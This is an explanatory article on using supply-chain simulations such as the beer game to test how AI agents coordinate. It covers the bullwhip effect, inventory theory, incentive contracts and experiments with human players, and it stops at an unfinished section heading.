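# Multi-agent supply-chain simulations as tests of AI coordination, and how far their results can be trusted

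## How a supply chain becomes a test for several agents

A supply chain is the line of firms that a product passes through on its way to the customer. A factory makes the product, a distributor and a wholesaler store it and pass it on, and a retailer sells it. Each firm decides for itself how much to order, usually without knowing what the others hold or plan. Teachers and researchers have simulated such chains since about 1960, at first with people playing the firms. In many recent simulations, a separate AI agent runs each firm, and researchers measure whether the agents can together serve the customer at low cost. Some agents are programs that learn by trial and error inside the simulation (multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL). Others are large language models that receive a description of the firm's situation and output an order.

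Many of the simulations derive from the beer game, a classroom exercise that MIT developed to show management students how delays affect a system.

### The rules of the beer game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes the standard version. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each of which is called an echelon. Customers order beer from the retailer, who ships it from stock and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler orders from the distributor, and the distributor from the factory. Each player's only decision each week is how much to order from the next firm up or, at the factory, how much to brew. Orders a player cannot fill become backlog, which the player must fill later. A case in stock costs its owner 0.50 a week and a case of backlog 1.00. The players try to minimize the four firms' total cost.

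Two features make the game hard. First, only the retailer sees what customers buy. The other players see only the orders of the firm directly below them, and players may not talk. Sterman admits that people seated around one board could glance at each other's stock, which software agents cannot do. Second, there is a delay, called the lead time, between placing an order and receiving the goods. In the version given to language models in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), an order takes two periods to reach the supplier, the goods take two more to arrive, and brewing takes three.

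Each firm starts with 12 units in stock and 4 units in every slot of the pipeline. In Sterman's sessions, customers bought 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. He told the players the game would run 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock as the end approached.

### What a doubling of demand does

A small calculation shows why such a mild change causes trouble. With a lead time of four weeks, the retailer has 12 units on the shelf before week 5 and 16 on order, four for each week of the lead time. Those 16 units are its supply line, the goods it has ordered but not yet received.

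Now suppose the retailer wants 12 units on the shelf and ignores the supply line. Each week it orders what customers bought plus the number of units the shelf is short of 12. In week 5 customers take 8, 4 arrive, and 8 remain on the shelf, so the retailer orders 8 + 4 = 12. In week 6 the shelf is down to 4 and the retailer orders 16. Nothing from these larger orders can arrive before week 9, and until then the retailer keeps reordering the same missing units. The table shows twelve weeks for this retailer, together with a wholesaler who uses the same rule and a distributor who always delivers in full. Net stock is stock on hand minus backlog.

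| Week | Customer demand | Retailer's net stock | Retailer's order | Wholesaler's net stock | Wholesaler's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 8 | −4 | 24 | −8 | 36 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 20 | −24 | 56 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 20 | −44 | 80 |
| 11 | 8 | −4 | 24 | −44 | 76 |
| 12 | 8 | −8 | 28 | −28 | 60 |
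| 13 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 14 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| 15 | 8 | 76 | 0 | 116 | 0 |
| 16 | 8 | 96 | 0 | 176 | 0 |

Customer demand rose by 4 units and then stayed constant. The retailer's orders peaked at 28 and the wholesaler's at 80, and by week 16 the retailer held twelve weeks' worth of beer. Sterman compares this kind of ordering to a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. The retailer in the table is an exaggerated case, since Sterman's own players took into account, on average, about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

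A firm can avoid this problem by basing its orders on its inventory position, which is its stock on hand, minus its backlog, plus its supply line. An order-up-to policy, also called a base-stock policy, orders whatever brings the position back to a fixed target. Before the change, the retailer's position was 12 + 16 = 28. With 28 as the target, the retailer in week 5 has 8 on the shelf and 12 on the way, a position of 20, so it orders 8. It orders the same amount in every later week, passing customer demand on unchanged. If the wholesaler does the same, the two firms' combined cost over weeks 5 to 16 is 108, compared with 464 for the pair in the table.

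Because the target of 28 suits the old demand, the policy leaves the retailer with a standing backlog of 8. To get its 12 units back, the retailer would have to raise the target and place one much larger order. This is one reason even sensible firms adjust their orders by somewhat more than the change in demand they see.

The bullwhip effect is the growth of order swings from the customer towards the factory. Its usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of an echelon's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. Over weeks 1 to 16, the ratio in the table is about 30 for the retailer and about 261 for the wholesaler. Under the order-up-to policy, the retailer's ratio is exactly 1 and the wholesaler's is 1.25. The wholesaler places the same orders as the retailer two weeks later, so the ratios differ only because the sixteen-week window covers a different part of each series.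 Ratios from short games contain a good deal of such noise.

Definitions also differ. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) divides by the variance of the next echelon's orders rather than the variance of customer demand. Under that definition, the wholesaler in the table scores 8.6 instead of 261.

A low ratio doesn't mean that a chain is doing well, either. A firm that orders the same amount every week has a ratio of zero, but *The Stationary Beer Game* (Chen and Samroengraja, 1998) calls this a terrible strategy in the long run because nothing ever corrects the stock. One of the language-model chains that Joo and colleagues ran had ratios below 1 at every echelon in normal weather but still cost 77% more than the order-up-to chain, mainly because it held too much stock. Cost is therefore the safer measure,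 either for one echelon (local cost) or summed over the chain (system cost).

### The game in formal terms

Researchers who train agents usually model the supply chain as a Markov game, in which several agents act at the same time in a shared, changing state. *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) defines the game by the number of agents *N*, the set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*ᵢ for each agent, the transition probabilities *P*, a reward *r*ᵢ for each agent, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The version in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also includes an observation function, which determines which part of the state each agent observes.

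For the beer game the pieces are as follows.

- The state is everything on the board: each firm's stock and backlog, and every order and shipment in transit.
- The observation of agent *i* is its own part of the board, meaning its stock, its backlog, its supply line and the order that has just come in.
- The action is a whole number of units to order, zero or more.
- The transition is the bookkeeping of the game. Goods and orders move one slot along, firms ship what they can, and the next customer demand appears.
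- The reward, if each agent answers for its own costs, is *r*ᵢ(*t*) = −(0.5 × stock + 1.0 × backlog) for that week.

Each agent looks for a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, that maximises its discounted return *J*ᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ *r*ᵢ(*t*). With γ = 0.95, a cost ten weeks away counts for about 60% of the same cost today. The discount matters because an order placed now affects only later weeks, so an agent that counted only the current week's reward would have no reason to order.

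The formula describes a trained agent well, since training pushes the policy towards higher return. It is less accurate for a language model that has not been trained on the task, because researchers state the goal in the prompt and calculate the score afterwards, and nothing guarantees that the model's orders will serve that goal.

### Shared scores and separate scores

The same simulator can pose two different problems, depending only on how the agents are rewarded. In the cooperative version, every agent receives the same reward, the negative of the system cost, so that *r*₁ = *r*₂ = *r*₃ = *r*₄. With local observations, this is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a team whose members cannot see the whole state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a textbook account. In the other version, each agent receives its own profit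 or the negative of its own cost. The agents' interests then partly agree and partly conflict, which makes this a general-sum game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) also calls this the mixed setting.

Whether agents share a score or have separate ones affects how a bad result can be explained. If a team with a shared score does badly, the cause cannot be conflicting interests, so it must be what the agents know or how well they plan. With separate scores, each agent may also have done well for itself while raising the chain's total cost. In the table above, the retailer's orders started the swing, but the retailer bears only 126 of the total cost of 464 and the wholesaler bears the rest.

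*A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case. In a common variant of the game, all four firms pay for holding stock but only the retailer pays for shortages. If the other three agents each learn perfectly to minimise their own cost, they will order nothing in every period, and the retailer will never get any beer. To avoid this, Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues feed the total cost of the chain back to the learning agent during training, while it still acts on local information alone.

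Separate scores need not lead to conflict, though. Chen and Samroengraja let classes play either as a team or as separate cost centres. In the cost-centre version, each player pays according to the stock level it would have if its supplier never ran out, plus a shortage penalty set for its position in the chain. Under these charges, rational players who minimise only their own costs also minimise the cost of the whole chain. So to tell whether agents that maximise their own rewards are in conflict, one needs to know how the designer set those rewards.

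Other designs create the conflict deliberately. Akatsuka and colleagues simulate three factories that buy parts from two suppliers, one cheap with little capacity and one expensive with plenty. Half of each factory's reward is its own profit, and half depends on whether the chain as a whole delivers enough orders on time. If all three buy from the cheap supplier, parts arrive late and the shared half of the reward falls. At least one factory ought to buy the expensive parts, but none has a reason to volunteer. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a recent testbed, separates the companies' interests further. It scores each company on its final cash plus the value of its goods, and disqualifies any company that fills less than 90% of its customer's orders.

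In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) describe real firms as neither fully cooperative nor fully competitive, and argue that AI research has focused too much on games that are purely one or the other. The survey of earlier MARL work in *Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025) finds more studies of cooperative supply chains than of competitive ones. Even Joo and colleagues, whose agents represent four separate companies, instruct every agent to minimise the cost of the whole chain. A good score in their simulation is evidence of how the models perform with a shared goal, but doesn't show how they would behave if each company had its own goal.

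### Why researchers choose this setting

The game appeals to researchers partly because it is simple to state but hard to play. An agent picks one number per period, but the consequences arrive weeks later and mix with those of everyone else's choices. For this reason, *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tasks for language models, includes a 25-step beer game as its test of decisions under partial information and delayed effects. Amar adds that the firms have mixed motives. They gain by sharing information but could also gain by colluding against the end customer, and researchers can use the rules of a game to distinguish the two. The experiments are also cheap, with Amar's whole pilot costing less than a dollar in model fees.

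Some versions of the supply-chain game also have a known best policy, which gives them a reference point that many multi-agent tests lack. In Chen and Samroengraja's game, where customer demand varies at random around a mean that everyone knows, the optimal policy costs 125 dollars per period in the long run and 196 dollars per period over the first thirty. The classic game, in which demand jumps from 4 to 8, has no such theoretical optimum, so Sterman had to search for good rules by computer. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the best policy for a firm whose partners order irrationally. This matters for tests of coordination because any agent with unreliable teammates is in the same position.

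Human play is the other reference point. By 1987 thousands of people had played the game, from high school students to chief executives, and controlled experiments such as Croson and Donohue's (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, have since added more results. This long record is a drawback when testing language models, because they have probably read about the game. Joo and colleagues never name it in their prompts, to limit recall, but a capable model might well recognise it from the four firms, 12 units and two-period delay.

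### What a result can support

A headline such as "AI agents coordinate a supply chain" can mean three things, each much broader than the last: that a particular method does well in a particular simulator, that these agents coordinate well in general, or that a real supply chain would behave the same way.

Even a claim about one simulator needs a benchmark policy run in the same simulation on the same demand paths, with enough repetitions to separate the method's effect from luck. When Amar reran games with the same model, prompts and customer demand, the factory's bullwhip ratio in one game went from 6.9 to 113.4. With three demand paths, Amar's conclusions about how a particular model reacts to a fire at the supplier did not hold up in the rerun. A much narrower finding did, that both of the models that played twice amplified demand more than a rule that simply passes orders on.

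To learn about the agents themselves, a researcher has to change the simulator and see which results stay the same. Two studies from November 2026 show how much results can vary. Amar's three small language models amplified demand 7 to 25 times at the retailer, while the four larger models tested by Joo and colleagues had average amplification ratios below 1 at every echelon in normal weather. This gap may not come from the models, because nearly everything else differs too. In Amar's simulation, companies lose the sales they cannot fill, face a cash limit, are each responsible for their own results and play 12 periods. In Joo and colleagues' simulation, companies carry backlogs, know the distribution of demand, share one goal and play 40 periods.

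Even the benchmark policies differ widely: Amar's order-up-to policy has a bullwhip ratio of about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the top of the chain, while the one Joo and colleagues use stays between 1.06 and 1.19. Amar's policy re-estimates demand every period and the other keeps its target fixed, which probably explains much of the gap. So neither study can establish whether language models in general cause a bullwhip effect. Both also fill all four roles with copies of one model, so they measure how a model coordinates with itself. To support a general claim, the pattern would have to hold across teams of different models, several sets of rules and several prompt wordings.

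More simulation alone cannot show whether these results hold in real supply chains. Sterman, who thought his results suggestive, listed what someone would have to check in actual firms: whether their orders swing as the players' orders did, whether the same ordering habit causes the swings, and whether the habit persists when managers have more time and better information. He wrote that it is not credible that individual managers forget what they have on order. He thought the oversight more likely arises across a market, where each firm knows its own orders but not the total. If so, the real chain and the game could show the same swings for different reasons, and a remedy that works in the game might not help the firms.

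Recent authors differ in how far they generalize from simulations to real supply chains. Joo and colleagues note that their chain has one product, one port and a factory with unlimited capacity, and that it may be far from real ones. Long and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents can already handle the decisions behind core supply-chain functions, because in their best set-up the agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams in the same game. They defend the comparison by citing research in which students and professional managers play the beer game about equally well. However, the game leaves out parts of a manager's job, such as dealing with suppliers who default, late or incorrect data, and products that share a truck. Supporting their conclusion would require evidence from firms that let agents place real orders, with records of what the firms ordered and sold before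 and after the change.

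## What inventory theory predicts

For some simulated supply chains, a researcher can use inventory theory to calculate, before running any agents, the lowest cost that any set of decisions could achieve and the cost to expect if every firm looks after only itself. The theory also shows that orders can swing more than demand even when nobody makes a mistake, so a high bullwhip ratio doesn't by itself show that the agents decided badly.

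### The lowest possible cost

Early inventory models mostly dealt with a single warehouse and assumed that its delivery time didn't depend on how much it ordered. Clark and Scarf (1960), in *Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem*, pointed out that this assumption fails in a supply chain, because delivery time also depends on whether the supplier has the goods. The retailer's best order therefore depends on the wholesaler's stock, which depends on the distributor's.

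Clark and Scarf solved the problem by counting stock differently. van Houtum (2006), in *Multiechelon Production/Inventory Systems*, defines a firm's echelon stock as everything on its own shelf, plus everything further down the chain, minus the customers' backlog. At the start of the beer game the wholesaler has 12 units on its shelf, 8 on their way to the retailer and 12 on the retailer's shelf, so its echelon stock is 32. Adding the goods on their way to the wholesaler gives its echelon inventory position. Clark and Scarf proved that the chain's total cost is lowest when every firm orders up to a fixed target for this position. The proof needs several assumptions:

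- The firms form a single line, and one decision-maker sets all their orders to minimise the total cost.
- Lead times are fixed.
- Customer demand in each period is independent of earlier demand and follows one known distribution that never changes.
- Customers wait for goods that are out of stock, and only their waiting counts as a shortage cost.
- Holding and shortage costs rise in proportion to the number of units. Other convex cost functions also work.
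- The outside supplier at the top of the chain never runs out, and no firm has a capacity limit.

The calculation starts at the retailer and moves up the chain. *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts* (Cachon, 2003) gives the formula for a chain of two firms. Suppose holding a unit costs 0.25 a week at the supplier and 0.50 at the retailer, and a waiting customer costs 1.00 a week. The retailer's target should cover demand over its lead time with probability (0.25 + 1.00) / (0.50 + 1.00), or 83%. The supplier's target balances its own holding cost against the extra cost that its shortages cause at the retailer.

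Although the proof assumes central control, the firms don't need to see each other's stock. Cachon notes that they reach the same minimum if each one tracks only its own inventory position and orders up to a suitable local target. Each firm then passes on the orders it receives. In a chain that meets the assumptions, agents therefore do no worse for having only local information, as long as someone who knows the costs and the demand distribution has already done the hard part, choosing the targets.

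Many simulations break at least one of the proof's assumptions. In the classic beer game, demand jumps, and each firm pays a penalty for orders it still owes the next firm. Amar's companies lose the sales they cannot fill. Later work has extended the proof to assembly lines, fixed batch sizes and some other cases. But for a warehouse that serves several shops, van Houtum reports that order-up-to policies are optimal only under a "balance assumption", roughly that the shops' stocks never become so unequal that it would be worth taking goods back from one shop and sending them to another.

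### Why sensible firms amplify demand

Under the optimal policy above, every firm's bullwhip ratio is 1. Firms whose circumstances are less tidy can have good reasons to order more erratically than their customers do. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, traced the bullwhip effect to four causes, each of which can operate when all the firms behave rationally:

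- Firms update their forecasts. A firm that receives a large order takes it as a sign of higher future demand, so it replaces the goods and raises its own stock target as well.
- Firms order in batches. A retailer who sells 4 units every week but orders every fourth week sends orders of 16, 0, 0 and 0. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The bullwhip effect in supply chains*, trace such batches to transport costs and to planning software that runs only weekly or monthly.
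- Prices vary. Buyers stock up during a discount and order little afterwards.
- Suppliers ration scarce goods. Suppose two retailers each want 80 units and the supplier divides its 100 units in proportion to their orders. If both order 80, each gets 50. A retailer who orders 160 instead gets 67, so both have a reason to exaggerate.

The beer game excludes three of these causes. Its prices never change, ordering costs nothing, and each supplier has only one customer, so nobody competes for scarce goods. Amplification in the game must therefore come from forecasting or mistakes. Simulations in which several firms share a supplier, such as the one by Akatsuka and colleagues, can reintroduce rationing.

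In a result that Long and colleagues cite as background to their own work, Frank Chen and colleagues calculated in 2000 how much amplification forecasting alone can cause. Suppose demand varies independently from week to week around a mean that the retailer doesn't know. Each week the retailer averages the last *p* weeks of demand and sets its target to *L* times that average plus a fixed safety stock, where *L* is the lead time in weeks. An order-up-to policy orders the latest week's demand plus any change in the target. As the latest week enters the average and the oldest drops out, the average changes by (*D*new − *D*old)/*p*, and the target by *L* times as much. The order is therefore

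order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × *D*new − (*L*/*p*) × *D*old.

Since the two demands are independent, the variances of the two terms add up, which gives

bullwhip ratio = (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

This is a lower bound, because a retailer who also re-estimates the safety stock from recent data adds more variation. With a lead time of 2 weeks and a 5-week average, the ratio is 2.12. For example, suppose customers buy 4 units every week except one, when they buy 9. The average rises by 1 and the target by 2, so the retailer orders 11. Five weeks later the 9 drops out of the average, the target falls by 2, and the retailer orders 2.

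The next table extends the calculation to four firms, all with *L* = 2 and *p* = 5. In the middle column, each firm forecasts from the orders it receives. In the right-hand column, every firm sees customer demand and sets a target for its echelon inventory position, which has to cover all the lead times between that firm and the customer. A firm whose calculated order is negative sends goods back.

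| Firm | Ratio if it sees only the orders it receives | Ratio if it sees customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 5.12 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 13.5 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 37.7 | 9.32 |

Sharing demand data cuts the factory's ratio by three quarters but still leaves it above 9. None of these firms ignores its supply line or gains at another's expense. Ratios this high can therefore come from a sensible rule, and don't by themselves prove that coordination failed.

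Averaging over 20 weeks would bring the retailer's ratio down to 1.22, and would be more sensible if mean demand never changed. But when the mean does change, a firm using a long average takes months to notice. How much amplification is excessive therefore depends on what the firm knew about demand, and a benchmark policy is a fair comparison only if it has the same information as the agents. A policy that is given the true mean will produce much steadier orders than agents who have to estimate it.

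### What selfish ordering costs

Conflicting interests are a separate problem, easiest to see when a retailer places one order for a single season. Suppose a product costs its supplier 2 to make and sells in the shop for 10. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and leftovers are worthless.

If one company owned both firms, it would keep adding units as long as the expected revenue from the next one exceeded its cost of 2. The chance of selling one more unit after *q* is 1 − *q*/100, so the company would stop where 10 × (1 − *q*/100) = 2, at 80 units. It would sell 48 on average, for an expected profit of 480 − 160 = 320.

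If the firms are separate and the supplier charges a wholesale price of 6, the retailer orders 40 units, the point where 10 × (1 − *q*/100) = 6. It sells 32 on average and earns 320 − 240 = 80, while the supplier earns 4 on each of the 40 units, or 160. Together they earn 240, a quarter less than they could. This happens even though both firms have full information and neither makes a mistake, because the retailer has no reason to count the 4 that the supplier would earn on each extra unit.

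The supplier cannot increase its own profit by changing the wholesale price, since it would earn 150 at a price of either 5 or 7. A buyback, in which the supplier pays the retailer for each unsold unit, does help. With a wholesale price of 6 and a buyback price of 5, an unsold unit costs the retailer only 1, and the retailer orders 80.

| Terms | Order | Retailer earns | Supplier earns | Chain earns |
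|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price 6 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Wholesale price 6, buyback 5 | 80 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Wholesale price 6.80, buyback 6 | 80 | 128 | 192 | 320 |

The buyback only moves money between the firms, so the chain's total profit rises because the order quantity changes. The distinction between a payment and its effect on decisions also matters for simulations in which a learned manager pays the agents.

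With a buyback of 5, the retailer gets the whole gain, so the supplier has no reason to offer it. Both firms are better off under the terms in the last row than under the plain wholesale price. Cachon shows that contracts of this kind can divide the profit in any proportion, but only if the wholesale price and the buyback are adjusted together. He therefore advises managers never to settle one before discussing the other.

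Losing a quarter of the best possible profit is fairly typical of this model. Cachon varies the shape of the demand distribution and finds that a plain wholesale price achieves between 74% and 79% of that profit. The percentage is highest when demand is most predictable.

### How large the gap is when firms keep ordering

In most simulations the firms reorder many times, and the suppliers hold stock too. *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain* (Cachon and Zipkin, 1999) studies a supplier and a retailer who each choose an order-up-to target once and then keep to it. Each firm pays for its own stock, and both pay a penalty when customers wait at the retailer. The paper compares the targets that minimise the total cost with the Nash equilibrium, the pair of targets at which neither firm can lower its own cost by changing only its own target.

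The retailer tends to hold too little stock because it bears only part of the cost of a shortage. Suppose a waiting customer costs the retailer and the supplier 0.50 a week each, and the retailer pays 0.50 a week to hold a unit. If the supplier never runs out, the best stock target for the chain would cover demand over the lead time with probability 1.00 / 1.50, or 67%. The retailer, counting only its own costs, would choose 0.50 / 1.00, or 50%. The supplier may hold too little because it ignores the retailer's share of the shortage cost, or too much because it ignores what the retailer pays to hold the extra goods that a reliable supplier delivers.

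Except in a few special cases, the equilibrium in this model costs more than the optimum, but the gap varies widely. When the two firms' shortage penalties were equal, Cachon and Zipkin found a median cost increase of 5%, and no more than 8% in 95% of cases. The gap became very large when one firm's penalty was more than nine times the other's. A retailer who hardly cares about shortages keeps too little stock, and the supplier can do little to compensate because it doesn't serve the customers directly. A supplier who hardly cares delivers late, so the retailer has to hold much more stock. Even then, the gap stays small if the supplier's lead time is short or if holding goods at the supplier saves little money.

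Total stock in the 2,625 scenarios that Cachon and Zipkin tested was on average only 3.3% below the optimum. The large losses came from holding stock in the wrong place, and they occurred without any bullwhip effect. The firms had conflicting interests, but their order-up-to targets were fixed, so they passed demand on unchanged and had a bullwhip ratio of 1. The forecasting firms in the earlier table had high ratios without any conflict of interest, so the ratio is a poor test of whether agents are cooperating.

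The dependence on equal penalties does not hold in every supply chain. Cachon (1999), in *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Management in a Two-Echelon Supply Chain*, studied a chain in which unserved customers leave and goods move from supplier to retailer without delay. The gap in this chain is largest when the two firms have similar profit margins. Because goods move without delay, only the total stock matters, and a firm that earns nearly the whole margin will hold enough by itself, but neither firm will if they split the margin evenly.

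Across Cachon's 990 scenarios, the median loss of profit was 0.36%, but the mean was 10.8% and the maximum 100%. Most of the large losses occurred where even the best policy barely covered the cost of holding stock. The averages depend heavily on which scenarios he included, so they don't estimate how much profit real firms lose through selfish ordering. A subsidy for the retailer's stock, which works much like a buyback, could restore the optimum in only 282 of the 990 scenarios. An incentive that works in a one-season model may therefore fail when firms reorder repeatedly.

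### Scoring agents against the theory

Where both the optimum and the selfish equilibrium are known, they provide a scale for the agents' results:

score = (selfish cost − agents' cost) / (selfish cost − optimal cost).

A score of 1 means the agents did as well as a single owner would, and 0 means they did as well as competent firms that each act in their own interest. The signs reverse when the score is calculated from profits instead of costs, so agents who earn 300 in the one-season example score (300 − 240) / (320 − 240) = 0.75. A score below 0 suggests poor planning, because conflicting interests alone would have caused a smaller loss.

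The scale works only if the selfish cost is well above the optimal cost. If the selfish cost is 105 and the optimal cost is 100, random variation of a few percent can move a team from one end of the scale to the other. A designer who wants to test cooperation in a chain like Cachon and Zipkin's should give the firms very unequal shortage penalties, because with equal penalties selfish and cooperative agents will have nearly the same cost.

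Theory also allows selfish agents to score above zero if they meet repeatedly, because they can punish each other for selfish orders. Cachon describes a 1999 model by Debo in which this threat restores the joint optimum under a plain wholesale price, provided the firms care enough about future profit. A high score in a long simulation may therefore come from self-interest.

The equilibrium calculations also assume that each firm knows all the costs and responds to them exactly. In Cachon and Zipkin's model, when one firm changes its target, the other's best target changes by a smaller amount, so firms that took turns responding would settle at the equilibrium. This argument does not guarantee that learning agents will reach the same equilibrium, because each agent sees only noisy costs that also depend on a partner who is changing at the same time.

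In larger networks, the optimum may be unknown. Cachon reports that this is already true for one supplier with several retailers, where there can also be several equilibria. He says chains with capacity limits are considerably harder.

*Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers combine theory and simulation in a problem of this kind. Up to 500,000 ordering policies, each for a different product, share a limited capacity to receive goods. Theory suggests charging all the policies a price for that capacity and letting each set its own orders, but no formula shows how much they will order at a given price. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on simulated responses to predict it. Its predictions of real inbound volumes were off by 11.1% on average, compared with 13% to 24% for simpler methods.

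Language models add behaviour that these theories don't describe. Contract theory can show when a manufacturer gains by exaggerating its demand forecast to make a supplier build more capacity, but it can't predict whether a language model will rely on that forecast, or how its order will change if someone rewords the prompt. An order-up-to policy gives the same order whenever the inventory position and the target are the same, but Long and colleagues found that language-model agents order differently when they face the same demand path again.

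## Experiments with human players

Inventory theory suggests that four firms that know the demand distribution and share one goal could pass customer demand up the chain unchanged. People who play the beer game do much worse. Researchers use the human players' results as a benchmark for AI agents, and some now ask whether language models could replace the human players.

### What Sterman's players did

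Sterman collected 48 games over four years and published the results in a 1989 journal article. The players were students at MIT's Sloan School of Management, executives on short courses and senior executives of a computer firm. Each player put a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest cost won it. Players kept their records by hand, and Sterman dropped games with serious accounting errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. Errors were somewhat more common in the games with the most erratic orders, so the remaining teams were probably a little better than average.

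The average team's cost was $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. The table gives averages for each firm. Customer demand peaked at 8 and had a variance of 1.6.

| Firm | Cost | Benchmark cost | Peak order | Order variance | Bullwhip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $383 | $46 | 15 | 13 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 | 19 | 23 | 14 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 | 27 | 45 | 28 |
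| Factory | $380 | $54 | 32 | 72 | 45 |

Sterman set the benchmark by simulating the game with many versions of one ordering rule and choosing the version with the lowest cost. The simulation used only information available to the players. However, he chose the version using the same jump in demand that the players faced, so part of the tenfold gap between their costs and the benchmark reflects hindsight.

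The same rule, with different settings, also describes what the players did. It is a case of anchoring and adjustment, a mental shortcut in which people start from a number they know and correct it for other things. Here the anchor is the order a player expects to receive, and the correction depends on stock:

order = forecast + α × (target − net stock − β × supply line).

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. Sterman estimated four settings for each player.

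| Setting | What it controls | Players' average | Cheapest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How far the forecast moves each week towards the latest incoming order | 0.36 | 0 |
| α | Share of any shortfall that the player reorders each week | 0.26 | 1 |
| β | Share of the supply line that the player counts | 0.34 | 1 |
| Target | Desired stock plus the counted share of the desired supply line | 17 | 28 (factory 20) |

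With the cheapest values the forecast never changes, and the rule becomes an order-up-to policy.

Suppose a wholesaler expects an order for 8 cases, has a backlog of 10 and is waiting for 40 that it has already ordered. With the average settings, the wholesaler counts only 13.6 of those 40 cases, sees a shortfall of 17 + 10 − 13.6 = 13.4, and orders 8 + 0.26 × 13.4, or about 11.5. If it counted all 40 and the other settings stayed the same, it would order fewer than 5.

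Only five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of their supply line into account. Sterman also estimates that players wanted about 14 cases on the shelf, close to the 12 they started with, but only about 8 on order, which was half of what they needed even at the old level of demand.

Two factories show how much this habit matters. One factory's player ignored the supply line and reordered 65% of the shortfall every week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50. The other factory's player counted the whole supply line and reordered 35% of the shortfall. That player's distributor was more erratic, with orders reaching 50, yet the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's.

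On average, the rule explains 71% of the variation in a player's orders. When Sterman simulated the teams with their estimated settings, the simulated costs were only about 5% lower than the real ones. These results don't show that players worked out the formula in their heads, and Sterman doesn't claim that they did.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell, although demand had stayed at 8 since week 5. The players blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused. Many thought better forecasts would have helped, but a perfect forecast won't stop a player from reordering cases that are already on order.

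### Known demand and shared inventory

Sterman's players did not know how demand would behave, so some of their overreaction could have been reasonable forecasting. Croson and Donohue removed that explanation by telling 44 business students that customers were equally likely to buy any whole number of cases from 0 to 8 each week, and leaving this written on the board. The game already excludes the other three operational causes of the bullwhip effect, so theory predicts no amplification.

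The students played in 11 teams for 48 weeks, without knowing when the game would end. Every team faced the same demand path. Each student earned $5 plus up to $20, depending on how the team's total cost compared with the other teams'. Order variance still rose at 27 of the 33 links between adjacent firms.

In a second experiment, another 44 students also saw a chart of all four firms' stock and backlogs. The table shows the average order variance in each experiment, with the bullwhip ratio in brackets. The ratios use the variance of the 48 demands the teams faced, which was about 6.9. Croson and Donohue's reference value is 5.33, the variance of a continuous uniform distribution from 0 to 8. Using that value would make the ratios about 30% higher.

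| Firm | Own stock visible | All stocks visible | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 (1.6) | 10.1 (1.5) | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 (2.7) | 17.0 (2.5) | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 (6.9) | 23.2 (3.3) | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 (8.4) | 36.4 (5.3) | 37% |

Students still made the supply-line mistake when they knew the demand distribution. In the first experiment, an extra case in stock reduced a student's next order by 0.24 cases on average, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. Under an order-up-to policy, both numbers would be 1. All 44 students in that experiment gave the supply line less weight than stock, as did 42 of another 44 who could see everyone's inventory.

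The chart must therefore have helped in some other way. Croson and Donohue suggest that distributors and factories used it to anticipate the orders about to reach them. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, although the experiment did not test it directly. If they are right, a company that wants steadier orders should first show the retailer's stock to the factory, rather than the factory's stock to the retailer.

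The benefit of sharing is less certain than the amplification itself. The original difference in order variance had a two-sided p-value of 0.056, so a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if sharing made no difference. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 224 at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The typical student's orders were steadier with sharing at both universities, but the difference was statistically significant only at Madison (p = 0.048, against 0.221 at Dallas).

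Both groups also included a few players whose orders varied enormously. At Madison, sharing lowered the median order variance from 31 to 20, but the mean rose from 1,148 to 4,647. Anyone comparing AI agents with these students could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they used the median or the mean.

### Distrust of the other players

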